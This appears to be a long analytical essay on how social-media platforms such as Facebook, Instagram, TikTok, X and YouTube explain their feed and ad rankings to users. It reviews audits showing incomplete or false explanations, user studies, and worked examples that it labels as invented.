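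The other objection is that seeing how a system works does not by itself give anyone the power to change it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue this in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which critiques the idea that people can hold a system to account once they can see inside it. They also argue that an algorithm is part of a larger arrangement of people and institutions, which a look at the code leaves out. If Facebook had told every user in 2018 exactly how much a reshare counted, a user who thought the figure absurd could have complained, posted less or left, but only the company could have changed it.

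Better wording would not answer this objection. Defenders of generic explanations can reply that people have to notice a ranking before they can question it. The unaware participants in the FeedVis study could not have asked Facebook to justify a filter they had never heard of, and most of the participants who answered the follow-up said they had since tried to influence their feeds. Rader and colleagues' results support the first part of this reply, since a few paragraphs of text made people more aware and helped them form a view about bias.

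The reply is convincing about noticing and questioning. But Ananny and Crawford can accept all of it, because a question has an effect only if someone who can change the ranking chooses to answer or has to. Users can put pressure on a company together, through the press or a regulator, and a public explanation helps because everyone can cite the same text. For a single user, it does little more than help them work around the ranking.

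### Meta's system pages in 2026

Companies now publish much more than Facebook did in 2013, and European law requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their rankings. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated on 29 June 2026, is a typical example. It covers the posts that Instagram suggests from accounts a user doesn't follow. It outlines how the ranking works, lists ways to customise it, and lists predictions with the signals behind them.

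The outline has three short steps, from gathering public posts to placing those with more predicted value higher. A reader who had never heard of ranking would learn that it exists and roughly what it is for. Judging by the 2018 experiment, text like this probably raises awareness of ranking.

The list of predictions goes much further, and much of it is hard to use.

| What the system predicts | One of the signals behind it | What a reader would still need to know |
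|---|---|---|
| How informative a post is | An assessment of its quality by a large language model | What the model treats as quality |
| How long the user will watch reels after opening one from the home feed | The ratio of an "engagement counter" to "vpvd" | What "vpvd" stands for |
| Whether the user will skip the first post in the feed | How often they opened the app in the past week | Why opening the app bears on this |
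| Whether the user will turn on a video's sound | How often they let other videos loop | How much turning on the sound counts |

The entry on informativeness illustrates Burrell's problem, because Meta explains the output of one model by naming another model whose output is no easier to explain. The signal about opening the app illustrates Selbst and Barocas's point about intuition. There may well be a solid statistical relationship between how often people open Instagram and whether they skip the first post, but knowing that Meta uses it doesn't help anyone decide whether doing so is sensible.

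The lists also leave out the weights, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a prediction raises or lowers a post's score. For example, Meta lists a prediction of how likely the user is to scroll on to the next post, but people scroll on both when a post bores them and when they are enjoying the feed and want more. Suppose a bored user starts flicking past cookery videos, and the predicted chance of scrolling on rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With an invented weight of −1, each video's score falls by 0.2, but with a weight of +1 it rises by 0.2 and the user is shown more cookery. A user who read Meta's list in order to steer the feed would not know which of these to expect.

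Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted brief, understandable explanations and thought that lay people might not follow technical ones. They cared most about explanations when a recommendation was unfamiliar or unexpected. Meta's list, however, is organized by prediction, so a user who wonders why their feed has filled with cookery would have to work out which predictions could be responsible. Meta also warns that the models and signals change frequently.

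The part about customising the feed is far more practical because it explains what each option does. According to Meta, pressing "Not interested" on a suggested post stops the system from showing any more posts from that author, and the system also tries to demote similar content. "Hide" permanently removes only that post and helps to limit similar ones, so it would better suit someone who likes a particular cook but is tired of her sourdough posts. Users can't tell this from the button labels, and would probably guess that "Not interested" is the milder choice. Other options hide suggestions that contain certain words, pause suggested posts for a time, or switch to a feed of followed accounts whose order Meta does not personalise.

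The user doesn't need to know about loops, sound or "vpvd" for any of this. If the descriptions are accurate, a plain statement of what a button does meets the fourth condition for control better than pages of signals can. Outsiders can also test such a statement by pressing the button and seeing what the feed shows next.

### X's published code

Meta lists the inputs to its ranking but leaves out the weights. X published its current weights in August 2026, showing that a predicted like counts for 0.5 and a predicted report for −234. This is still a generic explanation, even though it takes the form of numbers and code. X discloses less than Meta about the inputs to these predictions, partly because it no longer uses hand-engineered features, so the inputs have no convenient names.

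A weight does not determine a post's place until someone multiplies it by a prediction, and the predictions differ from person to person. Take two users who each have a 20 per cent predicted chance of liking the same post. For Ana, the predicted chance of reporting it is 1 in 10,000, and for Ben it is 5 in 10,000. These probabilities are invented, and the sums count only likes and reports:

- Ana: (0.5 × 0.20) − (234 × 0.0001) = 0.100 − 0.023 = 0.077
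- Ben: (0.5 × 0.20) − (234 × 0.0005) = 0.100 − 0.117 = −0.017

The post gains from these two terms in Ana's feed and loses from them in Ben's because of a difference of four in ten thousand, which neither of them could notice in their own behaviour. Publishing the trained models, which Twitter withheld in 2023, would not be enough for Ana to calculate her own figures. She would also need a record of her past behaviour and the list of posts that were competing for space when she opened the app.

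Most people would not attempt it. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* says that many users lack the technical knowledge to interpret algorithms meaningfully, even when companies open them up. For example, the people who spread the false rumour that one report cancels 468 likes had started from the correct weights.

Stray and colleagues sort the ways of making a recommender transparent into documentation, data, code and research, and observe that each may serve particular groups. Code serves people who can read it. A programmer can check whether the ranking favours some kind of account, or explain on a blog why the rumour about reports is wrong. Ordinary users benefit from published code mainly through what programmers tell them, and they have to decide whom to believe.

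An ordinary user might see from the weights that a predicted report counts for far more than a predicted like. Ben might conclude that he should report parking complaints until they stop appearing. If his reports raise the predicted chance that he will report similar posts, the large weight would push those posts down his feed. But he can't tell from the weight how many reports that would take, or whether they would affect posts about parking, posts by his neighbour or complaints in general. He would also be falsely accusing his neighbour of breaking a rule.

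## "Why am I seeing this?" and whether the answer is true, 2014 to 2024

Facebook offered its first user-specific explanations for ads. On 12 June 2014 it announced a tool that users could open from any ad. *Facebook offers users control on ads viewed* (2014) quotes the company as saying that the tool "explains why you're seeing a specific ad". Users could also add or remove the interests Facebook used to pick ads for them.

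Ordinary posts had no such tool until March 2019, when Facebook added "Why am I seeing this post?" to the menu in the corner of each post. Sethuraman (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This?*, wrote that users would see how they were connected to the post, for example through a friend or a group they had joined. They would also see the information that "generally has the largest influence" on the order of posts: how often they interacted with that person, Page or group, how often they interacted with that type of post, and how popular the posts from the accounts they followed were. Facebook illustrated this list with examples from the user's own behaviour, such as "You've commented on posts with photos more than other media types" (Netimperative, 2019). The same menu had shortcuts to controls such as "Unfollow", because people in Facebook's own research had said that transparency was not enough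 without them.

Readers can easily miss the word "generally". The connection to a friend or group explains how the post became a candidate for this user's feed. The rest of the explanation is close to generic, with a personal example attached. A user may well have commented on photos more than on anything else, but this photo may still have been placed where it is for a different reason.

TikTok followed in December 2022 with a panel called "Why this video?", which users reached through the share menu. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) listed four kinds of reason: the user's interactions, the accounts they followed or might like to follow, recent posts from their region, and popular posts from their region. A journalist at the news site dot.LA tried the panel on one video and got "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The journalist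 thought "similar" might refer to a Christmas song that was trending at the time, to videos with about as many likes, or to recipes, which the journalist often sent to friends. Someone who wanted fewer such videos would have to do something different in each case.

### Advertisements with known targeting

Outsiders usually can't check these explanations, because only the company knows why an item appeared. Explanations of ads can be partly checked, because anyone can buy an ad on Facebook and specify what sort of people should see it. Researchers who buy their own ads know in advance part of the reason a user sees them.

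For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues asked 35 people, mostly co-workers and relatives, to install a browser extension. It recorded every ad Facebook showed them, 26,173 in all, and the explanation behind each ad's "Why am I seeing this?" button. The researchers then bought 135 campaigns, harmless ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and aimed them at the volunteers. To make sure the ads were shown, they mostly bid €25 per thousand showings when Facebook was suggesting €7 or €8. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 explanations of their own ads from 14 people.

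Most explanations had two parts. After the words "One reason you're seeing this ad", Facebook named something that the advertiser had asked for, such as an interest in electronic music. After "There may be other reasons", it added an age range and a place that the advertiser might also have chosen. Andreou and colleagues defined their standards to fit this structure:

- An explanation is *correct* if the advertiser used everything listed in either part.
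- It is *incorrect* if the first part includes something the advertiser did not use.
- It is *misleading* if the first part is right but the "may" part includes something the advertiser did not use.
- It is *complete* if it lists every criterion that applied to this user.

Facebook's explanations were incomplete in all 79 campaigns in which the researchers targeted people with two or three particular attributes at once. Everyone who saw these ads had all of the attributes, but Facebook named only one.

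When the researchers combined two attributes of the same type, all 52 explanations named the more common one. For example, the explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) named video games. The rarer attribute would be more informative, because it narrows the audience more. A dishonest advertiser could also hide that an ad targets people interested in a particular illness by adding a very popular interest to the request, since users would probably learn only about the popular one.

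When the attributes were of different types, Facebook's explanation gave priority to demographic facts, then interests, then contact details that the advertiser had uploaded, and finally behaviour. In 26 campaigns the researchers combined an interest with an uploaded list of people, and Facebook named the interest but not the list. An interest can match hundreds of millions of users, whereas the longest of these lists had about 10,000 names, so being on the list was nearly the whole reason that a volunteer saw the ad.

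The location in the "may" part was often baseless. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation said that the advertiser might want to reach people where the volunteer was. Andreou and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software filled in the user's current location whenever the advertiser left the field empty, and they did not think Facebook meant to mislead anyone. By their definitions, the word "may" makes these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, though a user would hardly notice the difference.

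Other explanations were too vague to act on. If an advertiser used information from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, Facebook named the broker but not the information, which could have been the user's income. Facebook also had a page that listed the interests it had inferred about each user and why. About 97 per cent of the reasons were imprecise. For example, Facebook might say that the user had liked a page related to an interest but not name the page, so a user who wanted to remove the interest could not tell which page to unlike. But the reasons appeared to be true. When the researchers liked 22 pages from a new account, Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed all of them to page likes.

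The study's 35 participants were acquaintances of the researchers and don't represent Facebook's users, so we can't use the results to estimate how often explanations fail in general. But one incomplete explanation is enough to prove that Facebook did not always give complete ones, and the researchers found dozens. They acknowledge that their finding about which attribute Facebook tended to name is less certain.

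More importantly, Andreou and colleagues checked only the advertiser's part of the decision. Facebook's software runs an auction to choose which eligible ads a user sees, and they left that step for later work. An explanation could therefore have met all their standards and still omitted the software's part in choosing the ad.

Facebook expanded its ad explanations in 2019. *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* (Thulasi, 2019) says that the explanations had previously highlighted one or two of the most relevant reasons. Users would now see more of the interests and categories that had matched them with an ad, and where that information came from. The 2018 results therefore describe an older version of the tool.

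### When software picks the audience

The step that Andreou and colleagues left out has since taken on a larger role. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) notes that Meta has moved towards using AI to find an ad's audience, so advertisers need not give detailed criteria. If an advertiser asks only for adults in Australia, an explanation that mentions those criteria is correct and complete by the 2018 definitions, but it explains little about why a user saw the ad.

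For *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers recorded the first ten ads they saw each day on each of Facebook's website, Facebook's app and Instagram's app. They did this for three days in January 2023 and collected 180 ads. One was for a performing arts centre in Brisbane. Meta's explanation was that the centre wanted to reach people aged 18 and over whose primary location was in Australia.

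A Brisbane theatre is unlikely to have wanted its ad shown indiscriminately across Australia. Burgess and colleagues consider two possibilities. The theatre may have asked for a narrower audience, in which case Meta withheld the criteria. Or it may have asked for all Australian adults and left Meta's software to predict which of them would respond. In the second case, the explanation is technically right but omits how the ad reached this particular person.

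Explanations like this were common. The same team runs the Australian Ad Observatory, whose 1,817 participants had donated 789,557 records of Facebook ads by February 2023. In 40 per cent of these records, the explanation consisted only of age, gender and location.

A few explanations looked wrong. Meta told one of the researchers that they were seeing an ad for children's shoes because they had interacted with the brand on Facebook or Instagram. The researcher was certain they hadn't. They had bought a pair in a department store and sent their partner a photo of the shoes on Messenger, which Meta also owns, and they suspected that this was the real reason. Burgess and colleagues offer the story as an example of the theories people form when an explanation doesn't fit. Meta's explanation may still have been correct, since people forget what they have tapped on and the researchers could not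 check Meta's records.

In February 2023, a month after these walkthroughs, Meta added a "Your activity" section to its ad explanations. It lists things the user did that influenced the delivery of the ad, which addresses the omission Burgess and colleagues had noticed. The Meta engineers who built the section described the difficulties in a conference talk, *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023). They said that the models use extremely complex inputs and make connections between activity and ads that people don't find intuitive. The ad system also chains several models together, and the explanation has to be ready in one or two seconds, while the user is still looking at the ad.

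Castleman and Korolova also report that the activities in the new section come from machine learning models *similar* to those that help deliver the ads. An explanation produced by a second model can be a good approximation of the first, but someone has to check how faithful it is, and outsiders can't.

### The account that never commented

Software has always chosen ordinary posts without an advertiser's involvement, and ads were moving towards the same arrangement. Researchers can't buy a place in the For You feed with known criteria and compare those criteria with the explanation given. They can, however, control everything that an account has ever done.

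Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, audited TikTok with sock-puppet accounts, which researchers run by script. According to Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, some of these accounts did not engage with videos at all, while others liked videos, shared them or followed other accounts. The scripts collected a large set of short videos, together with TikTok's explanation for each video that had one. Mousavi and colleagues then compared the explanations with each video's published details and each account's complete history, both of which they knew for certain.

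They used the comparison to judge whether the explanations were accurate and how much they covered. If an account has watched videos but never liked one, the explanation "You liked similar videos" is inaccurate, whatever TikTok's ranking algorithm did. Coverage is harder to judge. If an account likes dozens of football videos and is then shown another, with popularity as the only stated reason, the explanation is probably incomplete. But the researchers can't see the ranking, so they can't be sure that the likes contributed.

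Many of the explanations were incompatible with what the accounts had done. In the clearest case, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country".

The 34 per cent figure is alarming for a user who believes the panel, and the share of unfaithful explanations may have been higher. Checking an explanation against an account's history catches only reasons that could not be true. If the account had commented on even one loosely related video, the same explanation for the same videos would have passed the check, even if the comment had no effect on their selection.

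The generic reasons have a different fault. A reason given for every video doesn't explain why a user got this one instead of another. If nearly all the candidate videos are popular in Germany, popularity there does not distinguish between them. But popularity may sometimes be the true reason. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used data from both real users and automated accounts. According to Mosnar and colleagues' summary, it found that only about 30 to 50 per cent of videos were personalised based on interests and interactions. For the rest, "popular in your country" alone might be closer to the truth than a list that adds a personal reason.

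### Taking the named cause away

A counterfactual test is a stricter check than comparing an explanation with someone's history. The tester removes the cause the explanation names, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the post still ranks where it did. If it does, the named cause did not put it there.

For example, after the company raised the comment weight to 5, the parking complaint scored 0.45 and the holiday photo scored 0.35.

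| Explanation under the complaint | What the test removes | Complaint's new score | Position against the photo (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You liked similar posts" | The like term, 0.05 | 0.40 | Still ahead |
| "You often comment on posts like this" | The comment term, 0.30 | 0.15 | Behind |
| "You often reshare posts like this" | The reshare term, 0.10 | 0.35 | Level |

The explanation about likes fails and the one about comments passes, but the complaint needed both the comment and reshare terms to rank ahead of the other post. Without the reshare term, the two posts tie. A one-sentence explanation therefore leaves out something that mattered, even with a three-part formula and only two posts.

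Real formulas are much longer. If the complaint's 0.45 came from 100 predictions that each contributed 0.0045, removing any one would leave 0.4455, still well ahead of the photo. The tester would have to remove 23 to move the photo into first place. No single reason passes the test, so a company that must explain the ranking in one sentence can only give a reason that fails it.

However, users control their own behaviour rather than the terms in a formula, and one behaviour can feed into several predictions at once. Suppose that the user's past likes on parking posts raise the predicted chances of both another like and a comment. If the tester deletes those likes and runs the models again, the predicted like might fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and the predicted comment from 0.06 to 0.03. The complaint's new score is then 0.01 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.26, which puts it behind the photo, so "You liked similar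 posts" now passes the test. This version of the test is the useful one for a user who wants to change the feed, because they can take back a past like.

The test so far has covered why the complaint ranks above the photo, but "Why am I seeing this?" is literally a question about why the post appears at all. If the feed has room for both posts, a score of 0.15 would move the complaint lower down but the user would still see it, so even the comment explanation fails. The user's connection to the neighbour passes the test, assuming that this is how the post became a candidate. Facebook's 2019 menu gave that reason, and it was probably faithful, though incomplete. The only remedy it suggests is to unfriend or unfollow the neighbour, which is a big step to take over one post.

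Only the company can run the full test, because it alone can delete something from a user's record and recalculate the scores. Outsiders can approximate it with pairs of scripted accounts that differ in a single action. If only one account likes cookery videos but both get the same cookery videos afterwards, the likes made no visible difference.

### Could TikTok's explanation have been true?

Some of TikTok's explanations may be true even when they seem absurd, because "similar" can mean almost anything. A ranking system may treat a cake video and a tractor video as similar because the same people watched both. TikTok may therefore be right to tell someone who has liked cake videos that they liked videos similar to one about tractors, even if that person has a narrower idea of similarity. But the explanation given to the account that never commented was false however loosely TikTok defines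 "similar", because the account had not commented on anything.

A better defence is that the sentence was a clumsy description of something real. A system can predict that a user will comment on a video, even if they have never commented before, because people with similar habits do. If that prediction pushed a video up and TikTok's software then selected the closest ready-made sentence, the user would see "You commented on similar videos". "People like you often comment on videos like this" would have been true. Other possible causes include a fault in the panel or a default sentence for accounts with little history. The audit can't show which of these happened.

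It makes little difference to the user's control which of them is right. A user who reads the sentence and wants fewer such videos will stop commenting or look for an old comment to delete, but this user has no comments to delete and can't stop other people from commenting.

The scripted accounts are a more serious reason for caution. They repeat a few actions in a way real people don't, and Mosnar and colleagues list artificial behaviour and a lack of diversity among the main weaknesses of such audits. TikTok may also handle them differently from ordinary users. If the panel falls back on stock sentences when an account has little history, the error rate for people who have used the app for years could be far below 34 per cent. Researchers could not measure that rate in the same way, because most long-standing users have commented on something. The figure applies to one account under artificial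 conditions, and it supports the conclusion that TikTok's panel could give false reasons in large numbers.

Mosnar and colleagues also requested the records of their own scripted accounts under European data protection law, which lets people ask a company for the data it holds on them. The records suggested that in some of their scenarios TikTok had not taken the accounts' likes and follows into account. Following did not seem to work at all on TikTok's website, even for accounts that weren't automated.

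This could distort an audit of explanations in either direction. If TikTok ignored an account's likes on 50 football videos, an honest explanation that leaves them out will look incomplete, and one that wrongly cites them will look accurate. The finding about comments is not affected, because even a platform that fails to register some actions has no reason to register comments that an account never made.

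### How long a finding lasts

Mosnar and colleagues tested whether earlier audits of TikTok would still give the same results. They mainly repeated two studies of what shapes the For You feed and took only some of their measures from Mousavi and colleagues, so they did not retest the explanations. Their results still matter because an explanation that names likes or follows is faithful only if likes or follows affect the feed.

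Getting the old tests to run took about nine person-months of work over five months. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages, and ads and live streams now appeared among the videos, so the team rewrote the code. It also chose more current interests for the accounts. In January and February 2025, the team ran the counterfactual test from outside the platform, using pairs of new accounts. One account in each pair was the control, and the other differed in one respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked them. Each account watched 250 videos in a session and returned for four sessions about a day apart.

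The original study, more than three and a half years earlier, had found that following an account had the strongest effect on the feed, and that watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. In 2025 watching had the strongest effect, and the effect grew with longer or repeated viewing. Someone who relied on the older finding would have tried to steer the feed by following and unfollowing accounts, and might have paid too little attention to which videos they lingered on.

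The evidence doesn't establish that TikTok changed its algorithm. The broken "follow" function on the website could account for part of the difference. The team had also changed its method, and it found that a different measure of personalisation, or small changes to an account's interests or how often it acted, could reverse a result. When the researchers repeated some scenarios within a short time, however, the results agreed, so findings of this kind seem to hold for weeks but may not hold for years. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, the research institute's own account of the project, therefore recommends continuous audits across several platforms, with scripted accounts that behave more like people.

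The same caution applies to the 34 per cent figure, because TikTok may have fixed the panel since then or made it worse. TikTok said at launch that it would keep expanding the feature and adding detail, and an updated panel would need a new audit.

### More detail, but is it true?

Since then, large checks of explanations have again focused on advertisements. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) analysed 48,511 ad explanations that volunteers in Germany had received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. They called an explanation precise if it gave actual values, such as an age range of 18 to 24, and broad if it only mentioned something like "your activity".

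| Platform | Share of explanation texts that were precise |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% |
| Facebook | 98.6% |
| X | 76.8% |
| YouTube | 1.1% |

Meta's explanations have become more specific since Facebook named only a single interest, but a precise explanation isn't necessarily faithful. The explanation for the Brisbane theatre's ad would count as precise because it gave an exact minimum age and a country. Benzaamia and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify whether an explanation is accurate on any platform, because they depend on what the platform chooses to disclose.

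The researchers were able to test YouTube with four new profiles: one not logged in, one with personalised ads off, one with personalised ads on but search history off, and one with both on. They made the same searches from each profile, such as "Rent a car", and recorded the ads that followed. Over 60 searches, 11 ads reached every profile. For the profile with both settings on, YouTube consistently gave the search terms as a reason. For the other three, it mentioned only the time of day and the general location.

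Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that YouTube used the search terms to target all four profiles but disclosed this only to some. This is probably right, since the same ad reached all four after the same search, but it isn't certain, because the ads came from other companies and the researchers did not know what targeting those companies had requested. A campaign aimed at everybody in Germany would also have reached all four profiles, though the explanation about search terms would then have been wrong. In either case, at least one profile got an explanation that was false or left out the main cause, unless Google delivered the same campaign to different profiles for different reasons.

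Explanations of ordinary posts have had less scrutiny. *Behind the Feed* catalogued 210 labels, notices and menus on six platforms, but it covered only what appears on the screen. To check how accurately these represent the decisions behind them, researchers would need either the companies' records or many more accounts whose whole history they know.

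## Whether users find, understand and believe explanations, 2019 to 2026

For *Behind the Feed*, Haoze Guo and Ziqi Wei examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded how many taps or other actions it took to reach each explanation, label or control. They found 210 of these, of 74 types.

| What the item concerns | Items | Visible beside the post | Links to something checkable | Offers a way to contest the decision |
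|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All | 210 | 18% | 14% | 5% |

"Something checkable" means a history, a log or a public archive, such as an ad library. The median item was two actions away, but items in settings were typically four away and those in help documents five. Guo and Wei call this "compliance by displacement", because a company can truthfully say it offers an explanation while keeping it where few people will come across it.

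Fifty-five per cent of all the items offered no direct action, 29 per cent let users act on content, for example by hiding it, and 11 per cent let them change a preference. Only 9 per cent stated what an action would affect or for how long. Someone who presses "Hide" on the parking complaint usually can't tell whether this will remove one post, all posts about parking or everything from that neighbour.

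The study counted interface elements and did not test whether the explanations were true or whether anyone understood them. Its percentages weight every item equally, although a user may see an ad label fifty times a day and never open a settings page. The 9 per cent is therefore a share of the items in the catalogue and does not mean that 9 per cent of recommended posts carry an explanation.

For *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults and collected screenshots and descriptions of the explanations participants found in their own feeds. Most explanations referred to the user's behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or sponsorship. So people can find explanations when a researcher asks them to look, but the study gives little evidence of how often they look otherwise.

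### How often people open explanations

The best field data come from Blendle, a Dutch news app that gave each reader a personalised selection of articles. In a 14-day experiment, ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, 2018) gave one group of readers the app's existing reasons, such as "you seem to like a long read every now and then", which came from rules of thumb. Another group got reasons from a system trained to imitate a counterfactual test, which measures how much changing each input affects the order of the articles.

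In both groups, readers looked at about 3.5 reasons for every 100 articles they read. Those who looked at any averaged fewer than two over the fortnight. The more faithful reasons did not significantly change how much people read or how often they looked at a reason.

The figure of one in 28 is a ratio of views to articles read, so it doesn't measure the share of readers who ever opened a reason. The rate may well be lower on a social feed, because its users scroll past far more posts than a news reader opens articles, and they spend only seconds on most of them. Platforms can presumably count taps on their "Why am I seeing this?" menus, but no comparable figure for a large social feed seems to be public.

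Ter Hoeve and colleagues concluded that Blendle could safely use the more faithful system, since it didn't put anyone off reading. The same result gives a company little commercial reason to do so. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations. Seven of the nine personalised their news to some extent, but none explicitly used tools for explaining algorithms. Interviewees saw explanations for readers as unnecessary, risky or a low priority. Low use would support that view, although readers may also ignore explanations because so little work has gone into them.

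### Asking for what Facebook already had

AKM Bahalul Haque and colleagues interviewed 30 Facebook users for *To Explain Or Not To Explain*. Some participants wanted short, non-technical explanations, mostly for unfamiliar content and only on request. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" menu already gave explanations on request, but Haque and colleagues report that most of the participants had not yet experienced explanations of this kind.

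The paper appeared in August 2025 but does not give the dates of the interviews. They probably took place around November 2022, when the researchers consulted web pages that the paper cites. Facebook's menu was then more than three years old. The participants all spent at least two hours a day on Facebook, so they should have had a good chance of finding the menu. Just over half were aged 18 to 24, and most were students. Some may have seen the menu without connecting it with the interviewers' questions, which used examples from shopping and film sites.

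Participants also meant different things by a short explanation. One wanted a sentence that named a similar group the user belonged to, gave this as Facebook's reason for suggesting the new group, and said that the two groups had eight members in common. This is much more specific than "you liked similar videos". Another participant wanted the topic, the aims and an executive summary.

Several users were more worried about their data than about the ranking. One could not understand how Facebook showed them things they had only thought about or discussed with a friend. An explanation such as "you may be interested in this topic" would not settle that worry, because it doesn't give the source of the information.

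Data was also the main concern for the 30 social media users in *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022), a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. They sorted cards with possible topics for a report on a platform's recommendations, and 16 of them returned to comment on mock-ups. The users wanted to know what data the platform used, whether any of it came from elsewhere, and what they could and could not change. They expected not to understand technical details, and one reported skipping them.

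Most had no interest in the algorithm's goals either, because they thought they already knew that it was meant to keep people engaged and make money. This complicates the argument that companies should explain why they chose their ranking rules. Even if a company sincerely wrote that it had given comments more weight to encourage conversation, many readers would take it for public relations. Luria suggests that companies state their goals briefly, admit their commercial interests, and then give specifics.

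Luria's participants also cared much less about what a feed hid than about what it showed. Hidden posts had upset many FeedVis participants, perhaps because they saw the actual posts, whereas Luria's participants sorted a card that mentioned hidden content in general. People's requests in an interview are a poor guide to what would matter to them once they saw it.

### Who understands them

The 2018 Facebook experiment showed that generic explanations could improve people's understanding of the feed, but later studies suggest that the benefit depends on what people already know. In *Understanding the “Why”* (2026), Alam, Rehman and colleagues ran an experiment using vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined situations. The 120 participants judged explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X on qualities such as clarity, trust and whether they could act on them.

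People with more algorithmic literacy, meaning knowledge of how algorithms work, rated the explanations more favourably. This effect was larger than any differences between platforms or styles of explanation. Alam and colleagues conclude that better design alone cannot solve the problem. But the ratings don't measure comprehension, and people who know about ranking may like a vague explanation because they can fill in the gaps. They may also differ from other users in age or attitude to technology, which could affect their ratings.

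A vignette leaves out much of what happens on a real feed. The researchers present the explanation, so participants don't have to find it. The post is not from their own feed, so they can't check the stated reason against what they remember doing. A person who has never commented on TikTok could recognise "You commented on similar videos" as false under a real video, but not under an imagined one. A vignette also can't show whether people would change a setting afterwards, or whether the feed would respond.

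Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, yet many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Both reactions make sense if an explanation is clear but incomplete, though Alam and colleagues call the combination a paradox. The doubts had some basis, since Andreou and colleagues had found Facebook's ad explanations incomplete.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency*, showed 240 people a fictitious short-video platform with an explanation, a control, both or neither. Each feature made the platform seem more transparent and legitimate, and made people more satisfied with it. Literacy made a difference only when the platform had at least one of the features. Moon and colleagues warn of a new digital divide, in which some users benefit from transparency more than others.

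The control made the algorithm seem more transparent, even though a button does not by itself tell anyone how a ranking works. People may have felt that the company was being open with them. If so, an explanation might create the same impression without containing much information.

### Explanations that say nothing

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) took the idea for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* from an experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go ahead of other people to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed, and when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94 per cent did. But 93 per cent also agreed when the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which is not a reason to go first.

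Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got fuller explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

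| Out of ten participants in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, eight of the ten people who had learned nothing about the processing felt that they understood it, a slightly higher proportion than among those who had received some details. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on surveys, because a company that asked users whether an explanation had helped them understand could get equally positive answers when the explanation told them nothing.

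The groups were tiny, and all the participants were Germans with a background in computing. One of the supposedly empty explanations promised users that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The participants in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so they may have been responding to the promise. The app was a dummy that only simulated its recommendations, so even the fuller explanations gained trust without describing a real calculation.

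Empty explanations may be less persuasive when people have opinions of their own. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also got "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI made its prediction. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of those with bogus explanations followed the AI. This may be because a stated reason gives people something to disagree with.

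A feed resembles both cases. People have firm opinions about which posts they enjoy, so a bad explanation is unlikely to make them like a dull video. They know much less about how a platform handles their data, so an empty statement about it could reassure them. One of Luria's participants said that a mock-up report for a fictional platform made them feel safer using it.

### One explanation at three lengths

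Designers of explanations have to choose between brevity and completeness. The parking complaint from the earlier sections, which ranks above the cousin's holiday photo, shows what each choice costs. The new details below are invented too. The shortest explanation fits under the post:

> You often comment on posts like this.

A medium one needs a small panel:

> Your friend posted this. It is high in your feed mainly because we think you may comment on it. We base that on your 12 comments on local complaints since June and on what people with similar habits do. "Show less" will lower posts like this for 30 days.

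A full one needs a page:

> We chose this from 500 posts by your friends, groups and Pages. We predicted a 5% chance that you would like it, a 6% chance that you would comment and a 2% chance that you would reshare it. A like counts once, and a comment or reshare counts five times, so this post scored 0.45. The next post, your cousin's photo, scored 0.35. In March we raised the weight on comments from 2 to 5. With the old weight, the photo would have come first. You can see the 214 signals behind these predictions.

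The short version passes the counterfactual test, but it suggests that the user can solve the problem by commenting less. The photo would move ahead only if the predicted chance of a comment dropped below 4 per cent. If the habits of similar users keep that chance at 5 per cent, the complaint still scores 0.40 and stays on top, even if the user never comments on a complaint again.

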